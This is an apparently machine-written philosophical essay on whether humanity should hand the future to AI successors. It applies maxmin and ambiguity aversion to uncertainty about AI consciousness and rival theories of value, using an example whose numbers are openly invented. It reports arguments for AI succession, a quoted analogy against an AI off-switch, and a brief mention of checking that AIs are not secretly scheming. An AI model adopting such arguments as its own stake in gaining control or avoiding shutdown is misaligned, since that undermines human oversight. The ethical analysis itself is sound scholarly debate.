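# Ambiguity aversion over rival moral theories in judging AI succession

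## The handover choice and its two kinds of uncertainty

AI succession is the permanent replacement of humans by AI systems as the beings who control and populate the future. The handover is the irreversible choice to let that happen. The alternative is a human-run future, in which people still decide the direction, however much they rely on AI. Some technologists and philosophers think the handover would be right under the proper conditions, and a few think so even if humanity died out afterwards.

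Whether they are right depends partly on what the successors would be like, above all on whether the successors would be conscious, meaning that they have experiences at all. It also depends on what makes a future good, which philosophers dispute. Someone who cannot settle either question might compare the worst outcome of a handover with the worst outcome of the alternative. Economists and philosophers have developed cautious rules like this for ignorance about facts, but extending them to ignorance about value is more doubtful. Nobody appears to have published an application of such an extended rule to AI succession, so the worked example below, including its numbers, is invented.

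### Who wants a successor

In September 2025 Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences on what he calls a "Worthy Successor". He means an AI so powerful and wise that people would "gladly prefer that it (not humanity) determine the future path of life itself", according to an article on an earlier San Francisco event that the Center for Genetics and Society republished.

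Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes the New York meeting. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, along with staff of think tanks that help shape US policy on AI. Faggella argued, roughly, that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity carries it as a torch carries a flame but may not be its best carrier. He asked why anyone should stand in the way if AI could take the flame much further and enjoy bliss that people cannot imagine. The audience applauded loudly. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company said that humans need not survive at all, because AI systems learned from human text and so the human spirit would in some sense live on. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, had told the symposium that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella replied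 that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson.

Turing Award winner Richard Sutton compares AIs to children and asks whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When an interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he said he saw nothing sacred in human DNA, according to the essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*.

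Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a philosophy blogger who was a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, makes a far more detailed and careful case in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*. The essay argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, because they could be more virtuous than people, much cleverer, and fast enough to cope when technology is changing very quickly. Only AIs that revise their values in response to moral argument would qualify. Before handing anything over, people should also have strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly scheming, and should have seen them do well with lower stakes, such as running a company. Humans would survive under this plan and might even keep the solar system. It still amounts to AI succession for most purposes, since Bentham's Bulldog expects digital minds with political rights to become so numerous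 that they would make nearly all decisions.

The argument depends heavily on the size of the stakes. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future optimised for a compromise among reasonable moral views has less than a tenth of the value of one optimised for the right view, and that an unguided future, the likely result if humans stay in charge, has less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. On those guesses, the human-run default achieves under one per cent of the possible value. The essay also argues that digital minds could be so numerous that they account for nearly all expected future welfare, even for someone who thinks digital consciousness improbable. This is expected-value reasoning, in which a small probability multiplied by an enormous quantity can still be enormous. A worst-case rule excludes this kind of reasoning.

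Much of the public debate in late 2026 concerned an outcome milder than human extinction. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, distinguishes successionists, who would accept the disappearance of humans, from "handoverists", who want humans to live on in comfort with a benevolent AI in charge. Teslo counts the blogger Scott Alexander among the handoverists and finds their vision bleak too, doubting that democracy would mean much in such a world or that most of humanity would ever have consented to it. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, repeats Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports this kind of handover, though this is only one observer's impression. Williams adds that the general public intensely dislikes the idea.

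Executives have mostly opposed a handover. Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", according to Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman later argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Anthropic's position is in dispute. Some of its employees believe that humanity will, and in many cases should, pass authority to superintelligent systems, according to Mills (2026) in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, rejected that account of his own views the same day and wrote that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination (Castro, 2026), but Williams does not believe his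 denial.

Some people who dislike the handover doubt that anyone will get to refuse it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience that the industry shares a "silent consensus" that machines will displace humans as the driving force of society, and that this consensus reflects a feeling of inevitability rather than approval, as The Harvard Crimson reported in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, knows of only one alternative that is not at least as bad, which is not to build superintelligent AI in the first place. If that is correct, the human-run future is available only to a civilisation that holds back, which may mean giving up a lot. A rule for choosing between two futures is useful only to people who can reach both, so the example below assumes that both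 are within reach.

### Ignorance of facts and ignorance of value

Two people could agree on every fact about the successors and still disagree about the handover. Faggella's argument depends on the successors being conscious, because consciousness is what he wants to pass on. The researcher at the drinks party appealed to a human inheritance, which could persist in machines that feel nothing. Vox's own reporter rejects the whole approach because value is always value to someone, and humans are valuable to themselves. In 2015 Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for not wanting digital minds to take over, and no experiment could have shown which of them was right.

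Questions of fact are those that evidence could in principle answer, though good evidence may not arrive in time. They include whether the successors would be conscious, and whether their world would be full of variety and discovery or the same thing repeated across a galaxy. Questions of value remain open even when the evidence is in. For example, someone who learned for certain that the successors would build a dazzling civilisation and feel nothing would still have to decide whether that civilisation was worth anything.

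An axiology, or theory of value, ranks outcomes and specifies how much better one is than another. Four axiologies matter here. On the consciousness theory, only conscious experience gives an outcome value. On the preference theory, value comes from satisfied preferences, whether or not their holder is conscious. On the complexity theory, it comes from richness, diversity, knowledge or achievement. On the human-centred theory, the continuation of humanity has a value that no successor could supply.

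Which moral theory is right can matter as much as what the facts are. Bentham's Bulldog gives an example from population ethics. Totalism ranks populations by their total welfare, so the best available outcome can be a vast number of barely happy lives. Critical-level theories count an extra life as an improvement only if its welfare exceeds some threshold. To a totalist, the critical-level theorist's ideal world might have about one per cent of the value of the best achievable world, while the critical-level theorist might consider the totalist's ideal world worse than nothing.

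One response is to let the AIs resolve the moral questions. Under the essay's proposal, reflective AIs would pursue the moral truth if there is one, and otherwise act as a parliament in which each theory has seats in proportion to the share of humans who would hold it after reflection. People could also question well-tested AIs about ethics before handing over. But Bentham's Bulldog expects most people to disregard moral advice that differs from what they already favour, and gives this as a reason to hand over instead of merely consulting. So the people choosing whether to hand over would very probably still be divided, and individually unsure, about value.

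### Credence, expected value and Ellsberg's urn

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The usual way to act on credences is to maximise expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adding up the products for each option, and picking the option with the highest sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor, Jill, has three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. Drug A will partly relieve it. Of drugs B and C, one is a perfect cure and the other is fatal, and Jill cannot tell which is which. If a perfect cure is worth 100, partial relief 90 and death −100, then B and C each have an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, while A has 90. Jill should therefore prescribe A, even though she knows that one of the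 other two drugs is better.

Jill's credence of one half makes the sum possible. Sometimes the evidence does not single out a credence, and in 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg devised a simple case in which this seems to matter. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. A player draws one ball and wins £100 if its colour matches their bet. Most people choose to bet on red rather than black, and most choose "black or yellow" rather than "red or yellow".

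Each choice looks sensible, but no single set of credences supports both. Preferring red to black implies thinking red more probable. Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" implies thinking black more probable than red, because yellow appears on both sides and cancels out. People seem to want known odds. Red wins in exactly 30 cases out of 90 and "black or yellow" in exactly 60, while the chances of the other two bets depend on the hidden proportion. This preference for options with known probabilities over options with unknown ones is called ambiguity aversion.

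Defenders of expected value consider the Ellsberg pattern an understandable mistake. They say that a player with no information about the sixty balls should assume an even split and be indifferent between the bets in each pair. Others say that the player has a good reason to treat known and unknown odds differently, and that a single credence doesn't capture that reason. They represent the player's state of mind with a credal set, a collection of probability distributions that the evidence leaves open. For Ellsberg's urn, the set contains one distribution for each possible division of the sixty balls.

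The corresponding rule, maxmin, ranks each option by the lowest expected value that any distribution in the set gives it, and selects the option ranked highest. It gives the popular choice in both pairs of bets. The bet on red is worth £33.33 whatever the division, while the bet on black is worth nothing if there are no black balls, so maxmin selects red. "Red or yellow" could be worth as little as £33.33, while "black or yellow" is always worth £66.67, so maxmin selects "black or yellow".

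Maxmin ranks each option by the worst average outcome that the evidence allows, not by the worst possible outcome. A rule based only on worst outcomes could not distinguish the four bets, since any of them can lose. Maxmin is the same as expected value when the set contains a single distribution, and it becomes a rule about the worst outcome when the set contains every conceivable distribution. How cautious it is therefore depends on how wide the set is, which someone has to decide.

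Maxmin can be applied to AI succession in two ways. Maxmin over facts takes one axiology as given, finds each option's lowest expected value across the credal set about the successors, and chooses the option whose lowest value is highest. Maxmin over theories applies the same rule to each option's lowest value across rival axiologies. The arithmetic is similar, but it is hard to say whether the reasons for the first carry over to the second. The urn contains a definite number of black balls. It is much less clear that there is a comparable fact about value to be ignorant of, or what a "known" probability for a theory of value would be.

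### The example

Three states are possible after a handover. In S1 the successors are conscious and their world is rich. In S2 their world is rich but they are not conscious. In S3 they are conscious but their world is monotonous. The scores are as follows.

| Theory | Human-run future | Handover, S1 | Handover, S2 | Handover, S3 | Empty universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | 10 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
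| Preference | 10 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Complexity | 10 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Human-centred | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each theory assigns the handover 30 if the successors have what matters on that theory and 0 if they lack it. The bad state is S2 on the consciousness theory and S3 on the complexity theory. No state is bad on the preference theory, and every state is bad on the human-centred theory, so learning more about the successors would not change how someone sure of either of these two theories values the handover.

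The credal set contains the distributions (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.1, 0.7), where the figures are the probabilities of S1, S2 and S3, together with every mixture of the two. It is much like an Ellsberg urn of 100 balls, in which exactly 20 are marked S1 and the other 80 are marked S2 or S3, with at least ten of each but an otherwise unknown split. The midpoint of the set is (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), which someone who insisted on a single distribution might use. On the consciousness theory, the handover's expected value at the midpoint is 0.2 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 30 = 18, compared with 10 for the human-run future.

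None of these numbers is an estimate. Advocates would say that 30 is far too low, since Bentham's Bulldog guesses that the best futures are worth more than a hundred times the human-run default. The ratio is only three so that the choice is close enough for different rules to give different answers. The table also favours the human-run future by treating its 10 as certain. Bentham's Bulldog's main fear about human control is that people would ignore the interests of digital minds and inflict suffering on a cosmic scale, which would score far below zero on the consciousness theory. The table also omits states in which the successors themselves suffer, or are neither conscious nor interesting.

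The table's largest assumption is that all four theories can be put on one scale. This requires a 30 on the consciousness theory to mean the same amount of value as a 30 on the complexity theory, and a 10 to mean the same amount on every theory. Nothing in the theories guarantees this, and the section on comparing value across theories examines whether anything could.

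## What four theories of value say about AI successors

Derek Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argued that humanity should one day arrange its own extinction and leave the planet to artificial beings with better lives. Shiller, a philosopher, set the argument out in explicit premises, so anyone who dislikes the conclusion can look for the premise they disbelieve. Which one that is depends largely on what they think makes a future good. The premises are roughly these:

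1. People will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, emotion, creativity and the capacity for relationships.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out the traits that spoil human lives, such as ageing, cruelty, arbitrary bias and desires that nothing could fulfil.
3. Where people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who those future beings are. Shiller calls this the Future Beneficence Principle.
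4. Resources are finite, and the land, energy and materials that sustain human beings would do more good if they sustained artificial ones.

Shiller concludes that people should let humanity die out and devote resources to artificial creatures once those creatures can have significantly better lives than humans and use resources more efficiently.

The Future Beneficence Principle needs the most defence. Nearly every large decision changes who gets born, so future people usually can't complain that a past decision left them worse off, since without it they would not exist. Shiller starts from a case that most readers will still think is wrong, in which we keep heating the planet for a modest gain today, even though the people who suffer will owe their existence to that choice. He then argues that nobody can condemn this and still think it acceptable to pass up an equally large improvement.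 It doesn't help to reply that lowering someone's well-being is worse than failing to raise it, because a choice that determines who will exist does neither. Also, if harms to the future counted and benefits did not, people would have to give up nearly every policy with long-run effects, because nearly all of them do some harm.

That last point shows only that benefits to future beings must count for enough to offset some harms, which is less than Shiller needs. Someone can accept it and still think those benefits count for too little to oblige a species to let itself be replaced.

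Shiller rules out extinction by force or suicide. He imagines each generation smaller than the last, with the final humans living in comfort among their artificial progeny. He leaves open whether replacement is an obligation, allows that people may have a right to natural children, and would accept a few small human communities for the sake of diversity. But he gives no weight to people's attachment to their own species, which he compares to bias in favour of one's own sex or race.

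### The consciousness theory

According to the consciousness theory, two futures with the same experiences are equally good, however else they differ, and a future with no experiences has no value. In the simplest version, hedonism, pleasure is good, pain is bad and nothing else matters in itself.

A thought experiment gives the theory much of its appeal. Suppose a doctor offers someone a treatment that will keep their body talking, working and writing affectionate letters for ten thousand years, but from tomorrow they will experience nothing. Most people would regard this as dying tomorrow. If a long, busy life without experience is worth nothing to the person living it, a galaxy full of such lives does not seem like an improvement. Some people who welcome succession also require that the successors be conscious. The title of Faggella's interview with the cosmologist Martin Rees, *If They're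 Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, sums up Rees's position.

The handover is therefore better than the human-run future in S1 and S3, where the successors are conscious. In S2, where they are not, the handover has the same value as an empty universe, however rich their world is.

Someone who holds this theory can accept all of Shiller's premises. S2 is the case in which the premise about building minds is false. Shiller admits that the possibility of artificial consciousness may be his most controversial assumption, and he defends it only in a footnote. He argues there that if artificial neurons can do everything natural neurons do, creatures made of them would act as humans do, and it would be hard to deny that they have experiences. This supports consciousness in machines that copy how a brain works. It gives much less support to consciousness in successors that are built differently, as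 today's AI systems are. Shiller thinks doubt on this point is very reasonable, especially doubt about whether anyone could ever know. He also warns people who find his conclusion repellent not to rely on this doubt, because better science might remove it and leave the moral question unchanged.

S2 is also the hardest case for the consciousness theory. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a society full of economic and technological marvels with nobody there to benefit, and calls it a Disneyland without children. Most readers share his sense that this would be a terrible waste, but the consciousness theory implies that such a society has a value of exactly zero. Even if these successors finished physics, wrote epics and kept their promises to one another for a billion years, the theory implies that all of it would be worth less than one pleasant second in the life of a mouse.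 Destroying it to give the mouse that second would make the universe better. Some people accept this conclusion on the grounds that there is nobody there to mind. Anyone who hesitates has some reason to think that experience is not the only thing that matters, even if it matters most.

S3 is awkward for the hedonistic version. Schwitzgebel notes in *Superhuman Moral Standing* that if moral standing comes from the capacity for pleasure and pain, a "superpleasure machine" capable of vastly more happiness than any human might deserve much greater weight than a human. On this view, a galaxy of such machines, all enjoying the same blissful moment again and again, would be an excellent outcome. A defender could reasonably answer that the content of an experience matters as well as its pleasantness, so varied experience is better than repeated experience. But this amendment lowers S3's score, and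 the example's score of 30 assumes hedonism without it.

### The preference theory

In its simplest form, the preference theory adds up the strength of every satisfied preference anyone ever has and subtracts the strength of every frustrated one. A preference is satisfied when the world is the way its holder wants it to be, even if the holder feels nothing and never finds out.

The main argument for the preference theory is that people want more than good experiences. A dying mother wants her children to do well after she is gone, and it would be odd to tell her that all she wants is to believe that they will. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. He expected most people to refuse it because they want to do things, not merely seem to do them. The preference theory explains the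 refusal without anyone having to tell people what is good for them.

The preference theory also makes the welfare of AI systems easier to establish. In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini combine the leading theories of mental states with the leading theories of well-being and conclude that there is a significant probability that some AI systems already have well-being or soon will. Their main examples are language agents, which are language models connected to a memory and a planning routine so that they can pursue goals over time. They also argue that a system can have well-being without being conscious. They don't claim to have proved either claim, and much depends on whether a goal stored as text is a desire in the relevant sense. But a preference theorist who agrees with them would see no loss of value in S2.

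The handover scores the same in all three states only if the successors get what they want, which the descriptions of S1, S2 and S3 don't guarantee. A conscious and richly varied civilisation whose members' desires were nearly always frustrated would score below the empty universe.

Suppose a system's only goal is that a certain lamp stay lit, and the lamp does stay lit. Engineers could make this goal as strong as they like, whatever strength means in such a system, and copy the system and its lamp across a galaxy. The sum of satisfied preferences would then be enormous, far larger than in any civilisation of ambitious beings who often fail. Hardly anyone thinks this would be a good use of the universe.

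Derek Parfit described a human version of the problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A drug gives no pleasure, but its users wake every morning with an overpowering desire for another dose, which they can always have at once. If satisfied desires add up, becoming an addict makes life better. Parfit suggested counting only global preferences, the ones people have about how their lives go as a whole, and most people would prefer a life without the addiction. This works less well for the lamp system, which has no view about its life as a whole unless its designers give it one. A preference theorist could instead count only what a being would want after ideal reflection. According to an essay in Forethought's newsletter, many philosophical views hold that whatever people would want in that condition is objectively valuable. But the lamp system might reflect for a thousand years and still want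 the lamp lit. To exclude that preference, the theorist has to add a rule about how sophisticated or worthwhile a preference must be, and value then no longer depends on satisfaction alone.

The preference utilitarian Peter Singer once defended a more drastic solution, the "debit view". On this view, creating a preference is like taking on a debt, and satisfying it merely pays the debt off. The lamps then add nothing to the universe, but neither do any other successors, so a handover can never score above zero. Singer used the idea to argue that persons are not "replaceable", meaning that creating a new person cannot make up for killing an existing one. McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally “replaceable”?*, argues that the debit view is untenable. One difficulty is that every human life leaves some preferences unsatisfied, so the view counts every birth as a net loss, even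 that of a very happy child, and ranks an empty universe above any inhabited one.

People alive today also have preferences, and most of them would presumably not want AI to replace humanity. A preference theorist cannot dismiss this as bias, as Shiller does, because on this theory a preference counts wherever it came from. A comfortable life for the last generation would not satisfy the preference either, since they want humanity to continue after them. Shiller's argument therefore leaves out something that counts against replacement.

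In the straightforward version, though, the omission makes no practical difference. Bostrom's estimates suggest that the reachable universe could support at least 10^58 digital people. If each of the eight billion humans had an objection as weighty as the lifetime satisfaction of a trillion successors, all the objections together would equal the satisfaction of 8 × 10^21 successors, a tiny fraction of the 10^58.

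Some preference theorists reject this sum. A commenter on Panickssery (2025), *Why I am not a successionist*, argues that possible beings have no preference for coming into existence, so not creating them isn't bad. The commenter compares counting their preferences to counting hypothetical votes in an election. Creating a being that will regret its existence can still be bad, but creating a contented one cannot be good. On this version, the preferences of existing humans settle the matter, and the handover is worse than the human-run future even in S1. Its defenders reject the Future Beneficence Principle, or at least the clause that extends it to beings who would not otherwise exist. The example's preference scores use the straightforward version, and a defender of this one would reverse the verdict in all three states.

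### The complexity theory

Richness, diversity, knowledge and achievement are good in themselves under the complexity theory, and experience adds no value. The handover is therefore worthless only in S3, where the successors' world is monotonous.

Perfectionism is the old idea that the good consists in excellence and accomplishment, whether or not anyone enjoys them. Many perfectionists, including the contemporary philosopher Thomas Hurka, take this excellence to be the development of human nature, and that version does not transfer easily to machines with a different nature. The version relevant to AI successors values deep knowledge or difficult achievement wherever they occur.

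G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that things can have value even if nobody experiences them. He asked readers to imagine two worlds that nobody will ever see, one exceedingly beautiful and the other a heap of filth. He thought it better for the beautiful one to exist. Many people share this intuition to some degree, but it is weak evidence because it is hard to imagine the beautiful world without imagining seeing it. Moore had largely given up the idea by 1912.

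Shiller makes a better argument in S3. He measures lives by their well-being, yet he grants that filling the Earth with identical artificial creatures would lose something of value, no matter how good their lives were. He answers that artificial creatures could be far more diverse than humans, who share one physiology and much the same psychology, and who have done great damage to natural diversity. They could be, but his case for replacement also depends on using resources efficiently, which favours finding the best design and copying it. So the possibility of a varied civilisation is poor evidence that anyone will build one.

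Dan Faggella, the organiser of the Worthy Successor symposium, combines the consciousness and complexity theories. He looks for two traits in a worthy successor, consciousness and autopoiesis. Autopoiesis is a biological term for self-creation, which he uses to mean the ability to keep evolving and to generate new kinds of experience and power. He writes of expanding "potentia", the full range of powers by which living things survive and act. If both traits are necessary, only S1 qualifies. In the example, which uses invented figures, S1 has a probability of 0.2 throughout the credal set, so a successionist with these criteria would value the handover at 6 and choose the human-run future, valued at 10.

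The complexity theorist has trouble defining complexity. One precise measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that can produce an object. Random noise scores highest, because nothing shorter than the noise itself will reproduce it. A defender can say that the relevant complexity is the kind found in libraries and rainforests, but so far this is a list of examples people like, not a definition. A worse problem would remain even with a good measure, because a civilisation that persecutes people in elaborate and ever-changing ways might be more complex than a contented village. If the theory gives experience no weight, the victims' suffering does not lower that civilisation's score.

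People sometimes support the complexity theory by observing that human values are complex, but these are different claims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did most to popularise the claim about human values, argued that no short formula captures what people care about, and that a future optimised for nearly all human values could still be dreadful if the formula left one out. His example was boredom. Without it, a civilisation might find the single best experience and repeat it for ever, which is S3. His claim is about how long a description of human values would have to be, and it does not imply that complex things are good. It counts against handing the future to a system that maximises complexity, since "maximise complexity" is another short formula. It also counts against treating any of these theories as a full account of what people care about.

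### The human-centred theory

The example uses an extreme version of the human-centred theory, in which a future without human continuation is worth nothing, whatever the successors are like.

Critics usually accuse such a view of speciesism, which Singer defined as a bias in favour of the interests of one's own species. According to *Science and Speciesism*, only a minority of ethicists have defended speciesism in any form, among them Shelly Kagan and Bernard Williams. In "The Human Prejudice", published after his death in 2003, Williams argues that humans matter to humans and that ethics is something humans do. On his account, nobody needs to show that humans matter more from the point of view of the universe, because the universe has no point of view.

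Bernard Williams tests this with a story about benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens who conclude that this part of the universe would be better without us. They might win the philosophical argument. Williams thought the only question left would then be "Which side are you on?", which Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) quotes in a discussion of animal experiments. With AI systems in place of the aliens, the story describes a handover to AI successors.

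*In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (Patrone 2013) contrasts this with the transhumanist view that belonging to the species *Homo sapiens* is nothing special. Critics reply that a white supremacist could also ask which side people are on. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016), which defends the essay, attributes this objection to the philosopher Julian Savulescu. He also objects that species membership is arbitrary and that the essay relies on a disputed assumption that a person's reasons must connect with what that person already cares about. Savulescu originated the principle that parents should select the child with the best prospects, which Shiller extends from embryos to machines.

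Another objection appears in Ned Hettinger's lecture notes, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*. Critics of speciesism do not need a cosmic point of view either, because a person can judge from a human point of view that humans don't matter more, just as Williams can judge that they do. This seems right, so the lack of a cosmic point of view does not decide the issue for either side.

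Nina Panickssery, an AI researcher, similarly defends a preference for humanity. She concedes that a definition of value requiring biological humans would be hard to justify, and says she opposes succession because she prefers her own kind. She would not sterilise or kill her family so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she thinks successionists are asking for something similar. She has no objection to slow change, as when chimp-like ancestors became human, if each generation endorses the next. She compares succession to an alternative history in which the chimps raised llamas for meat, and the llamas became clever and good, peacefully sterilised the chimps and took over. A commenter replied that he has a hardwired urge to hurt people who oppose him and works hard to suppress it, so people must still decide whether to endorse an instinct. Panickssery does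 endorse her preference, but that leaves other people free to reject the same preference in themselves.

Panickssery claims that people are permitted to favour their own, and she hopes most humans will want to do so together. This is not an axiology in the sense used here, because an axiology gives one ranking of outcomes, whoever is doing the ranking. She prefers her family to a stranger's, but says it would be weird to tell the stranger to share that preference. She also agrees that if human extinction were nearly inevitable, it would be worth trying to build a worthy AI successor. The human-centred theory in the example implies that this would be pointless, since a successor civilisation and an empty universe both score zero.

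A permission to choose the human-run future even where it scores lower does not itself score outcomes, so it has no row in the table. Someone who holds only this permission takes the scores from another theory, perhaps the consciousness theory. They could accept nearly everything in Shiller's paper, since he allows that people may have a moral licence to have human children anyway. Bernard Williams's position is harder to place, because his question is about loyalty and he doubts that there is any impartial ranking for loyalty to override. He would probably refuse to fill in the table.

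The row of zeros requires a stronger view than the one G. A. Cohen defended in an essay on a kind of conservatism. Cohen argued that people have reason to keep an existing valuable thing even when they could replace it with something somewhat better, because they value that particular thing and not just the amount of value in it. For example, nobody should replace a friend with a kinder, wittier stranger. Extended to humanity, this is a good argument that replacement involves a real loss. It does not show that the loss outweighs every possible gain, or that a gentle, conscious and inventive civilisation is no better than empty space. Such a civilisation is the hardest case for the theory as the example states it.

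Pope Leo XIV gave a religious version of human-centred ethics in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), which speaks of a "pressing duty to remain profoundly human", as Vox quotes it. According to Sanz de la Fuente in *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Carolina Sanz de la Fuente*, he also claims that AI imitates some human skills but has no conscience, feelings or experiences. If AI systems can never have experiences, then S1 and S3 are impossible, and a consciousness theorist would reject the handover along with the Pope. The duty to remain human would apply even if this factual claim were false. Vox's reporter finds this kind of answer insufficient because "human" has never been a fixed category; even the move to farming reshaped human jaws. That is a fair objection to preserving humans exactly as they are, but a weaker one to Panickssery's view, which values the chain of descent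 and the endorsement of each step.

The stronger human-centred view contradicts Shiller's unlisted assumption that nothing valuable about humans is irreplaceable. He sees that a sceptic might object, but the only candidate he finds for an irreplaceable value is naturalness, meaning that undirected natural forces produced us, and he calls it ad hoc to make that a chief virtue. Cohen's kind of value is a better candidate because it belongs to humanity as a particular thing with a particular history, and a successor could not acquire it by having better qualities.

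### Going extinct and being extinct

In 2025 the philosopher Émile Torres divided views about human extinction into three groups, using a superintelligence that kills everyone as the test case. The division depends on separating the process of going extinct from the condition of being extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be terrible if it involved suffering and early death, but they disagree about the condition that follows.

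On equivalence views, extinction is bad only to the extent that the process of going extinct is bad. If everyone freely decided not to have children, and nobody suffered as a result, nothing bad would have happened. Torres holds a qualified view of this kind. On further-loss views, the absence of humanity is an additional loss, perhaps a far larger one, because of the happiness, art, science or moral agency that will never exist. In Parfit's version, which is the most famous, the difference between a catastrophe that kills 99 per cent of people and one that kills everybody is much greater than the difference between peace and the 99 per cent catastrophe. On pro-extinctionist views, it would be better if humanity no longer existed, although most people who think so reject any violent means of bringing this about.

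An equivalence theorist has no objection to Shiller's gentle, voluntary dwindling, but no particular reason to want it either. If the absence of happy future beings is no loss, no one has to create them, so the Future Beneficence Principle loses its force. A preference theorist who counts only the wishes of existing people reaches the same conclusion.

People who hold the consciousness theory, the complexity theory or the straightforward preference theory are usually further-loss theorists, because the end of humanity would remove nearly everything they value from this part of the universe. But the right successors could make up for the loss. Some further-loss theorists define humanity broadly enough to include such successors. Bostrom has defined it as Earth-originating intelligent life, and Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include non-biological descendants of comparable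 moral status. On these definitions, AI systems could replace every member of *Homo sapiens* without human extinction. Two people can therefore agree that human extinction must not happen while one favours a handover to AI and the other opposes it. On the human-centred theory, the loss of humanity is permanent, because AI successors are the wrong kind of beings to make up for it.

The pro-extinctionists are less friendly to AI successors than their name suggests. David Benatar, the best-known of them, argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is not bad unless somebody misses out. This counts against creating any being that can suffer, biological or artificial. Shiller cites Benatar on how badly human lives tend to go, but assumes that artificial lives could go well enough to be worth creating. Benatar's asymmetry rules that out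 for any life that contains pain. Of the three states in the example, someone with his view could most easily accept S2, where the successors feel nothing.

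## Maxmin over facts about the successors

Suppose for now that the people choosing are sure of one theory of value and unsure only about the successors.

### The rule and its axioms

The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave maxmin its standard form, and Gilboa and Schmeidler published the final version in a journal in 1989. They treat an option as an act, which assigns an outcome to each state of the world. On the consciousness theory, for example, the handover is the act that yields 30 in S1, 0 in S2 and 30 in S3. If u measures the value of outcomes and C is the credal set, the value of an act f is

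V(f) = the minimum, over all P in C, of the sum over states s of P(s) × u(f(s)),

and the rule is to choose the act with the highest V.

Gilboa and Schmeidler also proved that people's preferences satisfy five axioms if and only if they choose as if they were following this formula for some u and some C. Three of the axioms are common in theories of choice, including the axiom that an act at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall. The other two, certainty independence and uncertainty aversion, distinguish the rule from expected value.

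Under the independence axiom of expected utility theory, someone who prefers f to g must also prefer a coin toss between f and h to the same toss between g and h, whatever h is. Certainty independence is weaker and requires this only when h is worth the same in every state. Under uncertainty aversion, someone indifferent between two acts must consider a random mixture of them at least as good as either.

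Suppose engineers have two designs for AI successors. Exactly one would be conscious, and nobody has any idea which, so the credal set includes every probability from 0 to 1 that it is the first. On the consciousness theory, handing over to the conscious design is worth 30 and handing over to the other is worth nothing. Each design's lowest expected value is therefore 0. But if people toss a fair coin to choose between them, the expected value is 15 whichever design is conscious, because that design has an even chance of being selected. The toss is a hedge, and uncertainty aversion requires people never to count a hedge as a drawback.

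Hedging also explains why maxmin has to drop the independence axiom. A maxmin chooser prefers a human-run future worth 10 to design A, whose worst case is 0. Suppose each option is replaced by a coin toss between it and design B. The toss between the human-run future and B could be worth as little as 5, while the toss between A and B is worth 15, so the preference reverses. Mixing in an outcome with a certain value can't reverse the preference. If that value is 4, for example, the worst cases become 7 for the human-run future and 2 for A.

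Critics of the rule can reply that the coin carries no information about consciousness. Once it lands on A, people face the same act they thought worthless before the flip, and by their own rule they should refuse it. This hedge works only for people who will stick to the result.

The theorem also does not ensure that the credal set matches what the evidence allows, because it derives the set from a person's preferences. Gilboa and Schmeidler offer two readings of the set. It may represent the beliefs of someone with too little information to settle on a single distribution, or it may contain the distributions that are actually possible in a statistical problem. On the second reading, their rule is the one the statistician Abraham Wald recommended in 1950 for experimenters who do not know the prior distribution. Anyone who uses the rule to decide about a handover needs a set that reflects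 evidence about AI systems, and the axioms do not supply one.

### One theory at a time

On the consciousness theory, the expected value of the handover is 30 times the probability that the successors are conscious. That probability is 0.3 under the distribution (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and 0.9 under (0.2, 0.1, 0.7). The expected value therefore lies between 9 and 27, and the worst case of 9 is slightly below the human-run future's 10.

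On the complexity theory, expected value depends on the probability that the successors' world is rich. The first distribution puts this probability at 0.9 and the second at 0.3, so the second now gives the worst case, which is again 9. The preference theory gives 30 under every distribution, and the human-centred theory gives 0.

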